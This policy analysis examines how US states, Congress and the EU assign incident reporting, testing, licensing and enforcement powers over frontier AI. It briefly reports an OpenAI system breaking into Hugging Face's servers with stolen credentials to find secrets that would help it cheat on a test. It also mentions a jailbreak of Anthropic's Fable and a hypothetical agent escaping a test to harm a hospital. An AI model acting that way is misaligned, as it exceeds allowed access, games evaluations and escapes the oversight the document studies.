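Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments start mostly with principles, closely oversee how developers apply them, and urgently build up regulators' expertise. They assume that regulators know too little to write detailed rules but can still judge whether a company's practices are adequate. If they are right, it matters a great deal at first which body holds the power, because that body must decide what the law leaves open. This would matter less later if the rules became more specific, as Schuett and colleagues expect.

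The FRONTIER bill let any outside auditor with "demonstrated competence" and no financial tie to the developer do the easier job of checking each year whether a large developer had followed its own framework. It reserved the harder job of judging whether a very large developer's framework was good enough for licensed IVOs.

People who can make that judgement are scarce. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues report that one contributor to *Trust but Verify* now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, another at Anthropic and a third at OpenAI. Three people are too few to describe a labour market, but their jobs show which employers a state office has to compete with.

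### Incident reports

This task requires a reporting duty for developers, a secure channel, and someone on call who can tell a serious report from a trivial one. A legislature can easily describe the task of receiving reports, but sorting them takes expertise. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues count how reports are sorted among the early choices that will shape California's system for years.

New York's final version of the RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The act assigns these reports to a new office inside DFS, but according to Davis Polk, that office can approve federal rules as an alternative standard for incident reporting.

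The laws also differ on which incidents developers must report. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the state definitions generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, while the June federal draft did not. In the July FRONTIER bill, "loss of control" of a model is reportable by itself. *Congress moves at tech pace* counts four kinds of reportable incident in that bill, three of which require no harm.

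This difference matters for events like the Hugging Face hack, which California said fell below its threshold. According to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), OpenAI's system used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to enter Hugging Face's servers, searching for secret information that would help it cheat on a test. Under the July bill, OpenAI would very probably have had to report a loss of control, although the bill doesn't define "loss of control".

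OpenAI later asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal to require that models be monitored during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another company's security. If developers did this monitoring themselves, the Office of Emergency Services would not learn what they found unless the legislature also widened the duty to report.

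### One report through several channels

Suppose all three state laws are in force in 2027. An AI agent escapes from a developer's test, breaks into a hospital's network and shuts down equipment, seriously injuring a patient. The developer discovers the cause at noon on Monday 1 March, after the danger has passed. The developer operates in all three states and sells the same model in the EU.

| Law or bill | First recipient | Deadline | Due in this example |
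|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | 16 March |
| RAISE Act, New York | Office within DFS | 72 hours | Noon on 4 March |
| SB 315, Illinois | State authorities | 72 hours | Noon on 4 March |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | 72 hours | Noon on 4 March |
| EU AI Act | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | 6 March, if the developer signed the EU's code of practice |

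The 6 March date comes from the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The FRONTIER Act would replace the state duties if Congress passed it. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill's ban on new state obligations targets all three state laws. By September the House had only referred the bill to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

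New York would receive a report about the hospital incident 12 days before California. The report to New York would give the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. California's Office of Emergency Services could send its copy to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or another state agency, according to the text of SB 53 on the legal database Counsel Stack. But SB 53 gives the Office no power to stop a model. Sending the report to the federal government might not help either, because no federal law yet gives an official express power to halt a dangerous frontier model.

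The FRONTIER bill would give that power to the Secretary of Commerce but send the report to the Under Secretary. If the Under Secretary ordered an extra assessment and the IVO, after a week's work, concluded on 11 March that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have until 14 March to tell the Secretary. Representative Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a separate House bill, would avoid this delay by sending reports directly to the Secretary.

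Now suppose the agent still controls equipment in a second hospital. The FRONTIER bill would give the developer 24 hours, until noon on 2 March, to tell a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction. The bill's 72-hour duty to tell the Under Secretary applies "except as provided in" the paragraph on these urgent cases. Read literally, this exception would let the developer tell the local police and never tell the Commerce Department. State attorneys general who had opted in might not be told either, because they receive copies of what the Under Secretary receives. A court might decide that the exception changes only the deadline, but Congress could remove the doubt by requiring both reports.

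### Demanding documents

A developer writes its own incident report, so officials often need to ask for more information. They need a legal power to compel answers, lawyers who can defend the request, and technical staff who know which documents are likely to exist.

Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require developers to provide the documentation that the Act makes them keep, and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, specify the information it wants and set a deadline. Before the Commission sends a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. A scientific panel of independent experts can also ask the Commission to make a request. The Commission gained these powers over frontier models on 2 August 2026 and made its first information requests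 that month.

Those limits would work for any holder, so a legislature could copy them into a functional grant. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no comparable power. The monitoring sections of the FRONTIER bill don't grant a general one either, although the Under Secretary could require more detail in incident reports by regulation and could see an IVO's full findings. IVO assessments apply only to developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A smaller developer would have to report an incident but could refuse to answer a follow-up question that the regulations didn't cover.

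### Inspection and supervisors' discretion

Inspectors can learn things that never appear in a document, because they sit in on meetings and question staff. They need a legal right to do so and time to get to know each company. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned teams of 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest American bank holding companies.

Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, proposes a system for AI modelled on banking supervision. He defines supervision as wide powers to gather information combined with discretion over how to act on it. A company would have to submit to supervision before it could train a model above a compute threshold. Supervisors would begin with regular reports on the company's activities, safety measures and test results, then ask for more where something worried them. At first they might only pass good safety practices from one developer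 to another. If they found a serious danger, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

The main reason for this discretion is that legislators can't list the right questions in advance, so supervisors must be able to follow up on whatever they find. Wills adds that companies have a reason to be frank, because an open company can expect lighter oversight. He accepts that supervisors may act arbitrarily or too harshly, and that companies may not know how to comply.

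His longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, argues that governments should use supervision only where no other approach can achieve their objective, where that objective matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and where supervision could succeed. Wills thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions.

The Hugging Face hack supports him to some extent, because a supervisor with a general right to ask questions could have asked about it even if no statutory definition covered it. But legislators can also widen the definition, as the FRONTIER bill does, which gives officials much less discretion than a general right would. The first state laws are too new for anyone to show that every milder approach fails.

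A drafter can define at least part of a supervisor's discretion by task. An invented clause might read:

> The supervisor may require a frontier developer to produce any record that bears on catastrophic risk, and shall give written reasons for each demand.

The clause lets whoever holds the power choose which records to demand, but it does not name a holder. This would probably work badly if a governor could reassign the task every few years. Staff would lose what they had learned about each developer, and developers would have less reason to cooperate with a supervisor they might never deal with again. A legislature that wants supervision in Wills's sense should therefore name the supervisor, even if it also describes the task.

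Discretion over how to respond is harder to define this way. If the supervisor could delay any release that worried it, its power would have almost no limits. The legislature would have to specify the kind of danger required, the evidence needed and the longest permitted delay, and each of these would reduce the flexibility that Wills wants.

### Testing models

To test a frontier model, officials need access to it, powerful computers and engineers who can design tests the developer has not already run. Some tests also require security clearances. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would have the Department of Energy run standardised evaluations, some of them classified, for dangers such as loss of control and weaponisation by foreign adversaries, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Few bodies have both AI engineers and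 access to weapons secrets, so a statute that described this task and gave it to "any competent body" would come close to choosing the agency.

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model to resolve doubts about compliance that documents leave open, or to investigate systemic risks. It can request access through an API (a connection that lets other software use the model) or by other technical means, including source code, and it can appoint independent experts to do the testing. The EU legislature therefore gave the legal power to the Commission but let it choose the testers. This arrangement suits the task because the best testers may work outside government.

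President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 relies on agencies that have more of the necessary staff, but it gives them no power to compel developers to take part. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency must decide which models qualify and develop a voluntary framework. Under it, developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", which the agencies would help them select. A developer could offer as little as one day, or decline to take part. The administration reportedly considered mandatory reviews but dropped the idea.

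### What confidentiality hides

Officials have good reasons to keep these reports secret. A description of a new security flaw could help attackers, and developers may write the reports more frankly if competitors can't read them. Hadfield would keep her registry's filings confidential too, and compares them to tax records.

California exempts incident reports, developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and employees' reports from its public records law. New York exempts incident reports and internal-risk assessments, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. California officials must also "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and security before sending a report to another body, while New York officials can choose whether to consider them. A cautious California official could cite that duty to withhold a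 report from the agency best able to act on it.

The FRONTIER bill would restrict incident reports to people with a "specific need to know" and exempt IVO reports from the federal Freedom of Information Act. The exemption doesn't mention incident reports, but the Act already protects confidential business information, so a journalist who requested them would probably receive little.

Under the bill, the Attorney General could sue a developer that broke its own safety framework, but is entitled only to a redacted copy of the annual compliance audit. The full copy goes to the Under Secretary, who can't sue. The Attorney General might obtain the redacted material during a lawsuit, but would first need enough evidence to start one.

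The public would mostly rely on annual summaries. California's begin by 1 January 2027, and those under the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER bill would begin a year later. An incident that New York officials reviewed in January 2028, just after the first summary, might not appear until January 2029. The summaries will also leave out company names, and because so few companies build frontier models, officials may have to remove a lot of other detail to stop readers from guessing which one was involved.

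This secrecy makes it hard to find out whether an agency ignored a warning. In the Hugging Face case, the victim announced the intrusion, but another victim might not know that an AI model was responsible or might prefer to keep quiet. The Office of Emergency Services may send full reports to the California Legislature but doesn't have to. Under the FRONTIER bill, Congress would receive only anonymised totals unless a committee demanded the originals. State attorneys general who opted in would see the reports as they arrived, so they would be the outsiders most likely to notice if the Under Secretary did nothing.

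## Licensing: who may approve models, developers and auditors

An official who reads a worrying report about a model can do little unless somebody can refuse or withdraw permission, which licensing makes possible. Frontier AI licences could cover releasing a model, running a company that trains one, or assessing another company's models and safety practices.

| What the licence covers | What the official must judge | What a refusal stops | Example |
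|---|---|---|---|
| A model | Whether this version is safe enough to release | One release | American AI Security Act |
| A developer | Whether the company can manage its risks | All the company's covered work | Wills's proposal for supervised training |
| A private assessor | Whether the assessor is independent and competent | The assessor's business, but no model directly | IVO licences in the FRONTIER bill |

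Licensing models lets an official respond to a particular danger, but requires a new decision for each release. Licensing developers requires fewer decisions, but revoking a developer's licence would stop its harmless models along with the dangerous one, so officials would hesitate to do it. A government that licenses auditors needs the fewest engineers, because the auditors examine the models. Its officials then know only what the auditors tell them.

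### What an approving agency must be able to see

Licensing AI models is usually compared to licensing medicines. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and Carson Ezell consider whether the method used for medicines would suit frontier AI. Under this method, which they call approval regulation, a company must run a minimum set of experiments on its product, and the government grants or refuses a licence based partly or wholly on the results.

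The FDA has a great deal of information about a drug before it decides whether to approve it. A drug is a fixed substance for a stated illness, and the company must file its plans before it tests the drug on people. Officials therefore know which trials the company started, including those that went badly.

Carpenter and Ezell found that frontier AI fits this method poorly. The product is hard to define, several companies may share in building and running it, and harm can spread from one place to another. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of the worst outcomes. They still thought that better tests, and experience with other kinds of AI regulation, could overcome some of these difficulties.

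Two models that Anthropic released in June 2026 show why the product being licensed is hard to define. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards for public use that Mythos partly lacks. An agency that approved Fable would be approving the safeguards as much as the model, and Anthropic can change the safeguards after release.

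The results of licensing depend heavily on the quality of the agency's tests. As an invented example, suppose developers submit 200 models over several years and 10 are too dangerous to release. The agency's test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones. The agency refuses 9 dangerous models and 19 safe ones, and approves the other 172, including 1 dangerous model. If the test catches only half of the dangerous models, the agency approves 5 of them and still refuses 19 safe ones.

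Even with the better test, about two-thirds of the refusals are mistakes, because safe models greatly outnumber dangerous ones. The agency will rarely find out which refusals were mistaken, since nobody gets to use a refused model. But if it approves a dangerous model, the public will hear about it. Officials therefore have a reason to refuse too often, which gives developers a reason to complain.

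An agency can keep its veto despite such complaints only if enough people trust it. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), Carpenter traced the FDA's influence to its reputation among doctors, scientists, companies and politicians. Drug companies planned their trials years ahead to satisfy the agency, because they expected it to refuse weak applications and others to support the refusal. A statute could give a new AI office the same veto, but the office might lack that support. If developers thought the president would overturn its first refusal, they would have little reason to run expensive tests for it.

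Guha, Lawrence, Gailmard and colleagues (2024) are more sceptical in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, which examines whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing are technically possible and whether government institutions could run them. A licensing office needs an agreed measure of safety, which researchers do not yet have, and experts who can apply it. Guha and colleagues also warn that regulators cannot achieve every goal at once. For example, a costly licence might prevent some dangerous releases while protecting large developers from smaller rivals.

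These objections are strongest against a licence that certifies a model as safe in general. An agency could more easily test for a few specific dangers, such as help with building a biological weapon, but it would then miss dangers nobody had anticipated.

### The export order against Fable and Mythos

The US government has already used an old export-control power much like a licence for individual models. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which exports of goods, software and technology need a licence. It can also send a company a private "is informed" letter requiring a licence for a particular export. Officials had often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

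Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic such a letter on 12 June 2026, three days after the company released Fable 5 to the public. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* carried Bloomberg's account of the text. Lutnick required Anthropic, "until further notice", to get a licence before giving either model to a foreign person anywhere, and threatened civil and criminal penalties if it did not comply. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic.

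Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. Lutnick's order left Americans free to use Fable and Mythos, but Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Commerce relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, he withdrew the licence requirement for both models. According to Thomas and colleagues, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. Lutnick kept the right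 to reimpose the requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

President Trump's order of 2 June expressly avoided creating any approval requirement for new models. Four weeks later, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026).

#### The legal basis

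Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two provisions that Lutnick relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

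Neither provision clearly covers what Commerce did. The regulation concerns specified countries, but Lutnick's order applied to every foreign person, including Canadians using Fable to draft contracts. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software remotely is not an export if they receive no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked this power.

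Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best reply, which is that remote access might transfer some of the technology through distillation. A foreign laboratory could send Fable a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers. But export rules treat the release of source code to a foreigner as an export and exclude object code, the form that computers run, even though skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source from it. The mere possibility of copying Fable's abilities therefore looks like a weak basis for the order.

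The regulations also generally do not cover software that its developer has published without restrictions, as the Institute for Law & AI noted in its earlier review of existing powers. A company might therefore need a licence if it kept a dangerous model on its own servers, but might not need one if it let anybody download the model.

#### What review was open

The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications alongside Commerce. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that an "is informed" letter needs no such review and that this one had none, according to S&P Global (2026).

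Anthropic could have appealed to Kessler under the export regulations, but his superior had signed the letter. Courts offered only limited help, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act. A company must generally argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, not just that it reasoned badly.

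Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, made the first of those arguments. It sued on 23 June, and The Next Web (2026) reported that it asked a federal judge to vacate the order. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which let the government argue that the judge had nothing left to decide. Legion could answer that Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose it.

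#### The government's reasons and its critics

Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The immediate cause was a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, that Amazon researchers had reportedly found. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak could help someone operate a cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts both this version and Anthropic's, in which the technique revealed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find.

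The public evidence does not show who was right about the danger. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic, but the government may have had information they lacked. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had tested Fable and approved it before release. If so, Anthropic had cooperated with the government before the government stopped it.

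Critics had a stronger case about the lack of standards. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick a dozen questions, including what evidence Commerce required, whether it had judged other models the same way, what would persuade it to lift the order and who would decide. A licensing system should settle such questions before a company applies. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the result "a licensing system in disguise". In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026), he argued that even the FDA, whose method he opposes for AI, gives companies more predictable procedures.

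Kessler gave Londoño's argument some support when he told the committee that BIS has "tools at our disposal" if developers ignore the voluntary route in the June executive order. OpenAI had also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, without any reported letter. Officials could say that they had to act quickly and that a published standard would have taken months to write. That may justify issuing an order on a Friday evening without explaining it, but it is a weaker excuse for lifting the order 18 days later without giving any criteria.

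The episode also showed that the power to stop a model and the expertise to assess it belonged to different parts of the department. BIS could stop a model, but when Representative Pramila Jayapal asked whether it had analysed the risk itself, Kessler said that this was the job of the department's AI centre, then called CAISI. The centre had no power to stop a model. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that it had about 30 staff and had conducted more than 40 evaluations.

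Rasser wants Congress to create a review agency and, separately, give it the power to act on its findings. He would also add options between approval and refusal. A developer might only have to fix a narrow jailbreak and watch for misuse, while a more dangerous model might be released only to a restricted group of users. Such conditions could have kept most of Anthropic's customers online in June, if the flaw was as limited as the company claimed.

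### Approval with a deadline

Representative Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would write into law a fixed procedure for NSA review. According to MeriTalk, the Commerce Department would set the rules in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA, and developers would have to submit a covered model before its first release and again before releasing a substantially modified version. They would also supply information about its training, safety tests and planned deployment.

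The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or assist with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the staff and security clearances to replace the government in this work. The NSA is a sensible choice for those dangers because it already has many people who understand cyberattacks and can read classified material. But the bill defines the NSA's task more narrowly than the public might expect from a safety check, so a model that deceived its developer without posing any of the listed threats could pass the review.

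The NSA would have 30 days to finish a review and could extend it by another 30. Letting developers release a model once that time runs out protects them from indefinite delay, but it also means that how many models get a full review depends on the NSA's staffing. Suppose the agency has two review teams and each review takes one team 45 days, so that each team can finish about eight a year. If developers submit 24 models and substantial modifications, evenly spread over the year, about eight will reach the market without a completed review. A third team would let the agency review all 24, but budget cuts could increase the number released without a completed review even if the law stayed the same.

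US drug law once had a similar default. Under a 1938 statute, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA intervened. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative later found to cause severe birth defects. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer handling the application, repeatedly found it incomplete and asked for more data, which restarted the 60-day period. Evidence of the birth defects emerged in Europe before the company could sell the drug in the United States. In 1962 Congress removed the default and required the FDA to approve each new drug expressly.

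An NSA reviewer would need a similar power to declare a submission incomplete. Otherwise a developer could send too little information and wait for the deadline. But if the agency could restart the review period at will, it could block a submission indefinitely, so Congress would need to list the required documents and perhaps allow only one restart.

Deadlines can also affect the quality of the decisions that agencies make in time. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs the FDA approved shortly before its deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA officials disputed the analysis. Drug reviews also take far longer than 60 days, so even if the analysis is correct, it supports a general worry about rushed decisions more than it supports any particular deadline for AI.

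### Licensing private assessors

The FRONTIER bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would license the IVOs that assess the largest developers, but it has no approval step for models. An applicant for an IVO licence would have to submit a plan to the Under Secretary describing the tests and measures it would use, how it would keep them up to date, how it would get a developer to fix weaknesses, and which staff and subcontractors would do the work. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

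The bill sets its actual safety standard in the definition of that phrase. A developer has reduced the risk enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its remaining catastrophic risk, taking into account the size and probability of each. Suppose a model is expected to bring benefits worth $100 billion and has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, so the model could pass. But many people would refuse a 1% chance of such a disaster however large the benefits, and the benefits might go mainly to people who would not suffer the damage.

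The bill does not say how to value benefits or estimate the risk of rare disasters. Each applicant would propose its own methods, and the Under Secretary would settle much of the standard by accepting or rejecting them. If two IVOs received licences for different methods, a developer could hire the one whose method favoured its models. The Under Secretary could reduce this problem by using the power to set minimum requirements for assessments.

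The grounds for taking away a licence are also specific. The Under Secretary must revoke it on finding any of the following:

- The plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO departs from its plan in a way that materially weakens its work.
- A material change compromises its independence.
- Models it verified do not achieve the acceptable level.
- New technology makes its methods obsolete.
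- It has failed to meet its other duties under the bill.

An IVO has a defence if a model it verified turns out to be inadequate. It must show that it reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the problem arose because the developer did not carry out the remedy. This is fair to an IVO whose advice was ignored, but it also gives every IVO a reason to list as many weaknesses as it can. A long list would protect the IVO's licence but make its most serious warning harder to find.

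Mandatory revocation may be too severe to use. Few developers would be large enough to need an IVO, so only a few IVOs could find work. If there were only two and the Under Secretary revoked one's licence, the other might not have enough engineers to take on its clients. An official who foresaw this would be tempted to avoid making the finding that requires revocation. Expert panels would advise the Under Secretary, who would still make these decisions.

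Very large developers would have to hire an IVO within a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with room for new clients, or within 90 days of becoming large enough, whichever is later. This leaves a larger gap, because if the Under Secretary never licensed such an IVO, no developer would ever need an assessment. An official who opposed the system could block it by setting standards that nobody met. Congress could avoid this by fixing a date after which the government must do the assessments itself.

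The bill protects IVOs in their dealings with developers. They can demand unredacted records and interviews with staff, and can decide how often to report, as long as they do so at least once every six months. Each report goes to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, which makes it harder for the developer to negotiate over the wording first. But the developer still chooses the IVO, and an IVO with three clients would lose a large part of its income if one left.

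Under California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, the state attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI systems. Certification would be voluntary, and developers that obtained it would gain a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage. Courts would therefore rely on a private body's judgement when an injured person sued, so a careless certification could deprive victims of compensation as well as let a bad model through.

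AB 1405, which Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the same year, was more modest. It would require AI auditors to enrol with the state before doing certain audits, and would let people report an auditor's misconduct. Enrolment is closer to registration than to licensing, because no official has to judge the auditor competent first. It would still help someone trace a bad auditor from one client to the next.

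### Boeing and delegated certification

US aviation regulators have long let private engineers do part of their work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether a new airliner is safe to fly, but it authorised a unit of about 1,500 Boeing employees to do much of the work of certifying Boeing's aircraft. An FAA office of about 45 people supervised them, and the FAA remained responsible for the certificate.

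Boeing's 737 MAX had new flight software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down after a false reading from a single sensor. In 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful at low speeds. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that some FAA flight-test staff knew about this change, but key certification engineers did not. The FAA certified the aircraft in 2017. MCAS later repeatedly forced down the noses of two 737 MAXs, which crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

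A House committee that investigated the crashes found that Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about a 2012 simulator test but did not tell the agency. In the test, a pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of the software, a delay Boeing considered potentially catastrophic. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

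The FAA had to defend a certificate that its engineers did not fully understand, while the people who understood the software worked for a company that wanted to deliver the aircraft on time. Questioning FAA officials could establish that they were responsible, but it did not give them the knowledge they had needed in 2016. In 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on the agency's behalf and to review certain new safety-critical features before delegating work on them.

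IVOs would be more independent than Boeing's certification staff, because the FRONTIER bill requires them to be separate from the AI industry. But a model could still change after its review, as MCAS did after the FAA's engineers first considered it. A developer might give a model new tools two months after an IVO's report, turning a tolerable weakness into a serious one. The bill provides for supplemental reports, but the Under Secretary would depend on the IVO to notice the change and understand its importance. If the Under Secretary's own engineers repeated a sample of each IVO's tests, they could catch some of its mistakes and would keep enough skill to question its conclusions.

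### An industry body modelled on FINRA

Some AI companies and legislators favour a single industry body instead of competing IVOs. Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules for US securities brokers, inspects them and can expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees FINRA. Developers that had to join a single body could not look for a more lenient assessor, but the whole industry would have a strong interest in influencing that body.

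In *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, Frazier (2026) explains how the government's role in this arrangement grew. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 let stock exchanges largely govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said the government should keep a "shotgun" behind the door and hope never to use it. After failures in self-regulation, Congress gave the SEC more power in 1975 to approve, review and change the exchanges' rules and decisions. The exchanges still did much of the daily work, but under close federal control.

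Frazier expects similar pressure on an AI body. If developers needed its certificate to release a model, that body could decide whether a company recovered billions of dollars in costs. The constitutional limits on private delegates would then require more government supervision, which would bring the appeals and delays the industry had hoped to avoid. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a broker through an expedited process before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI body could face the same obstacle if it tried to withdraw a model's certificate quickly.

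He would instead divide the work by subject and by how coercive it is. Specialised private bodies would develop tests and audit developers, each supervised by an agency that already knows the field. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency might supervise a body for cyber risks, and the Department of Health and Human Services one for biological risks. A federal agency would either make any decision to suspend a release or exclude a company from the market, or promptly review that decision before it took effect.

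This keeps the most serious decisions with officials who must answer for them. The division by subject is less convincing, because the same general-purpose model can write malware and explain how to grow a virus. Its developer might need approval from several bodies, each with its own tests and timetable. Frazier would have CAISI set common minimum standards and decide which models the system covers, which would reduce conflicts between the bodies. But an AI agent that escapes its developer's control may at first fit neither subject. Unless Congress required some body to test for that risk, each specialist body could approve the parts it understood and leave testing for escape to another.

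## Enforcement: who may order a halt and impose penalties

Private assessors and licensing officials can find faults in a model, but another body may have to make the developer act on them. Enforcement includes deciding whether a developer has broken a rule, ordering it to correct the problem, halting a model, imposing a penalty and prosecuting a crime. Legislatures often give these tasks to different bodies because the tasks call for different kinds of decision.

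An official may need to halt a dangerous model within hours on incomplete evidence, and can let it restart if the evidence proves wrong. A fine or prison sentence punishes a developer for something it has already done, so there is time for a full hearing and good reason to let a judge decide. Separating the power to halt from the power to punish also stops one official from acting as investigator, prosecutor and judge, but each body may wait for another to act.

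U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July 2026, the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Their bill would concentrate most enforcement power in the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), while the FRONTIER Act would spread it among several bodies. The EU's AI Act gives nearly all enforcement power to the European Commission.

| Task | FRONTIER Act, July text | AI Kill Switch Act | EU AI Act, for frontier models |
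|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a violation | Federal court, in a suit by the Attorney General or a state attorney general | DHS, after a hearing | Commission |
| Ordering a correction | Federal court, by injunction | DHS | Commission |
| Halting a model | Secretary of Commerce | DHS | Commission, by a request backed by fines |
| Imposing a penalty | Federal court | DHS | Commission |
| Prosecuting | Justice Department | The bill creates no crime | The Act creates no crime |

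Under the FRONTIER bill, an IVO that finds a very large developer's safety measures inadequate must recommend changes. The developer then has 14 days to tell the IVO what it has done or plans to do, and the IVO has another seven to give its opinion of that plan. The bill mentions "corrective action obligations", but no clause plainly requires the developer to carry out the recommendations, and the Under Secretary has no express power to order it to. A developer could apparently keep rejecting good advice until the danger became imminent, as long as it reported honestly. The Under Secretary might close part of this gap by adding a duty to fix problems to the minimum requirements for safety frameworks.

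### What the Secretary of Commerce must find

Section 8 of the FRONTIER bill, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model, but only after finding that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm by helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

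The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". This wording may give the Secretary much more discretion than "imminent" suggests, because a risk can be present long before any harm occurs. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon carries a risk today, even if nobody is likely to use it that way for years. A court would probably still give "imminent" some weight, but the government could cite the definition to support the broader reading.

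The Secretary must put the finding in writing, with the facts behind it and the main reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, the finding must also include a technical assessment that applies them. But the bill does not require the Secretary to publish methods, and a Secretary who published none would never have to prepare an assessment. The Commerce Department would therefore have a reason to keep acting without a published standard, as it did in its June export order against Anthropic.

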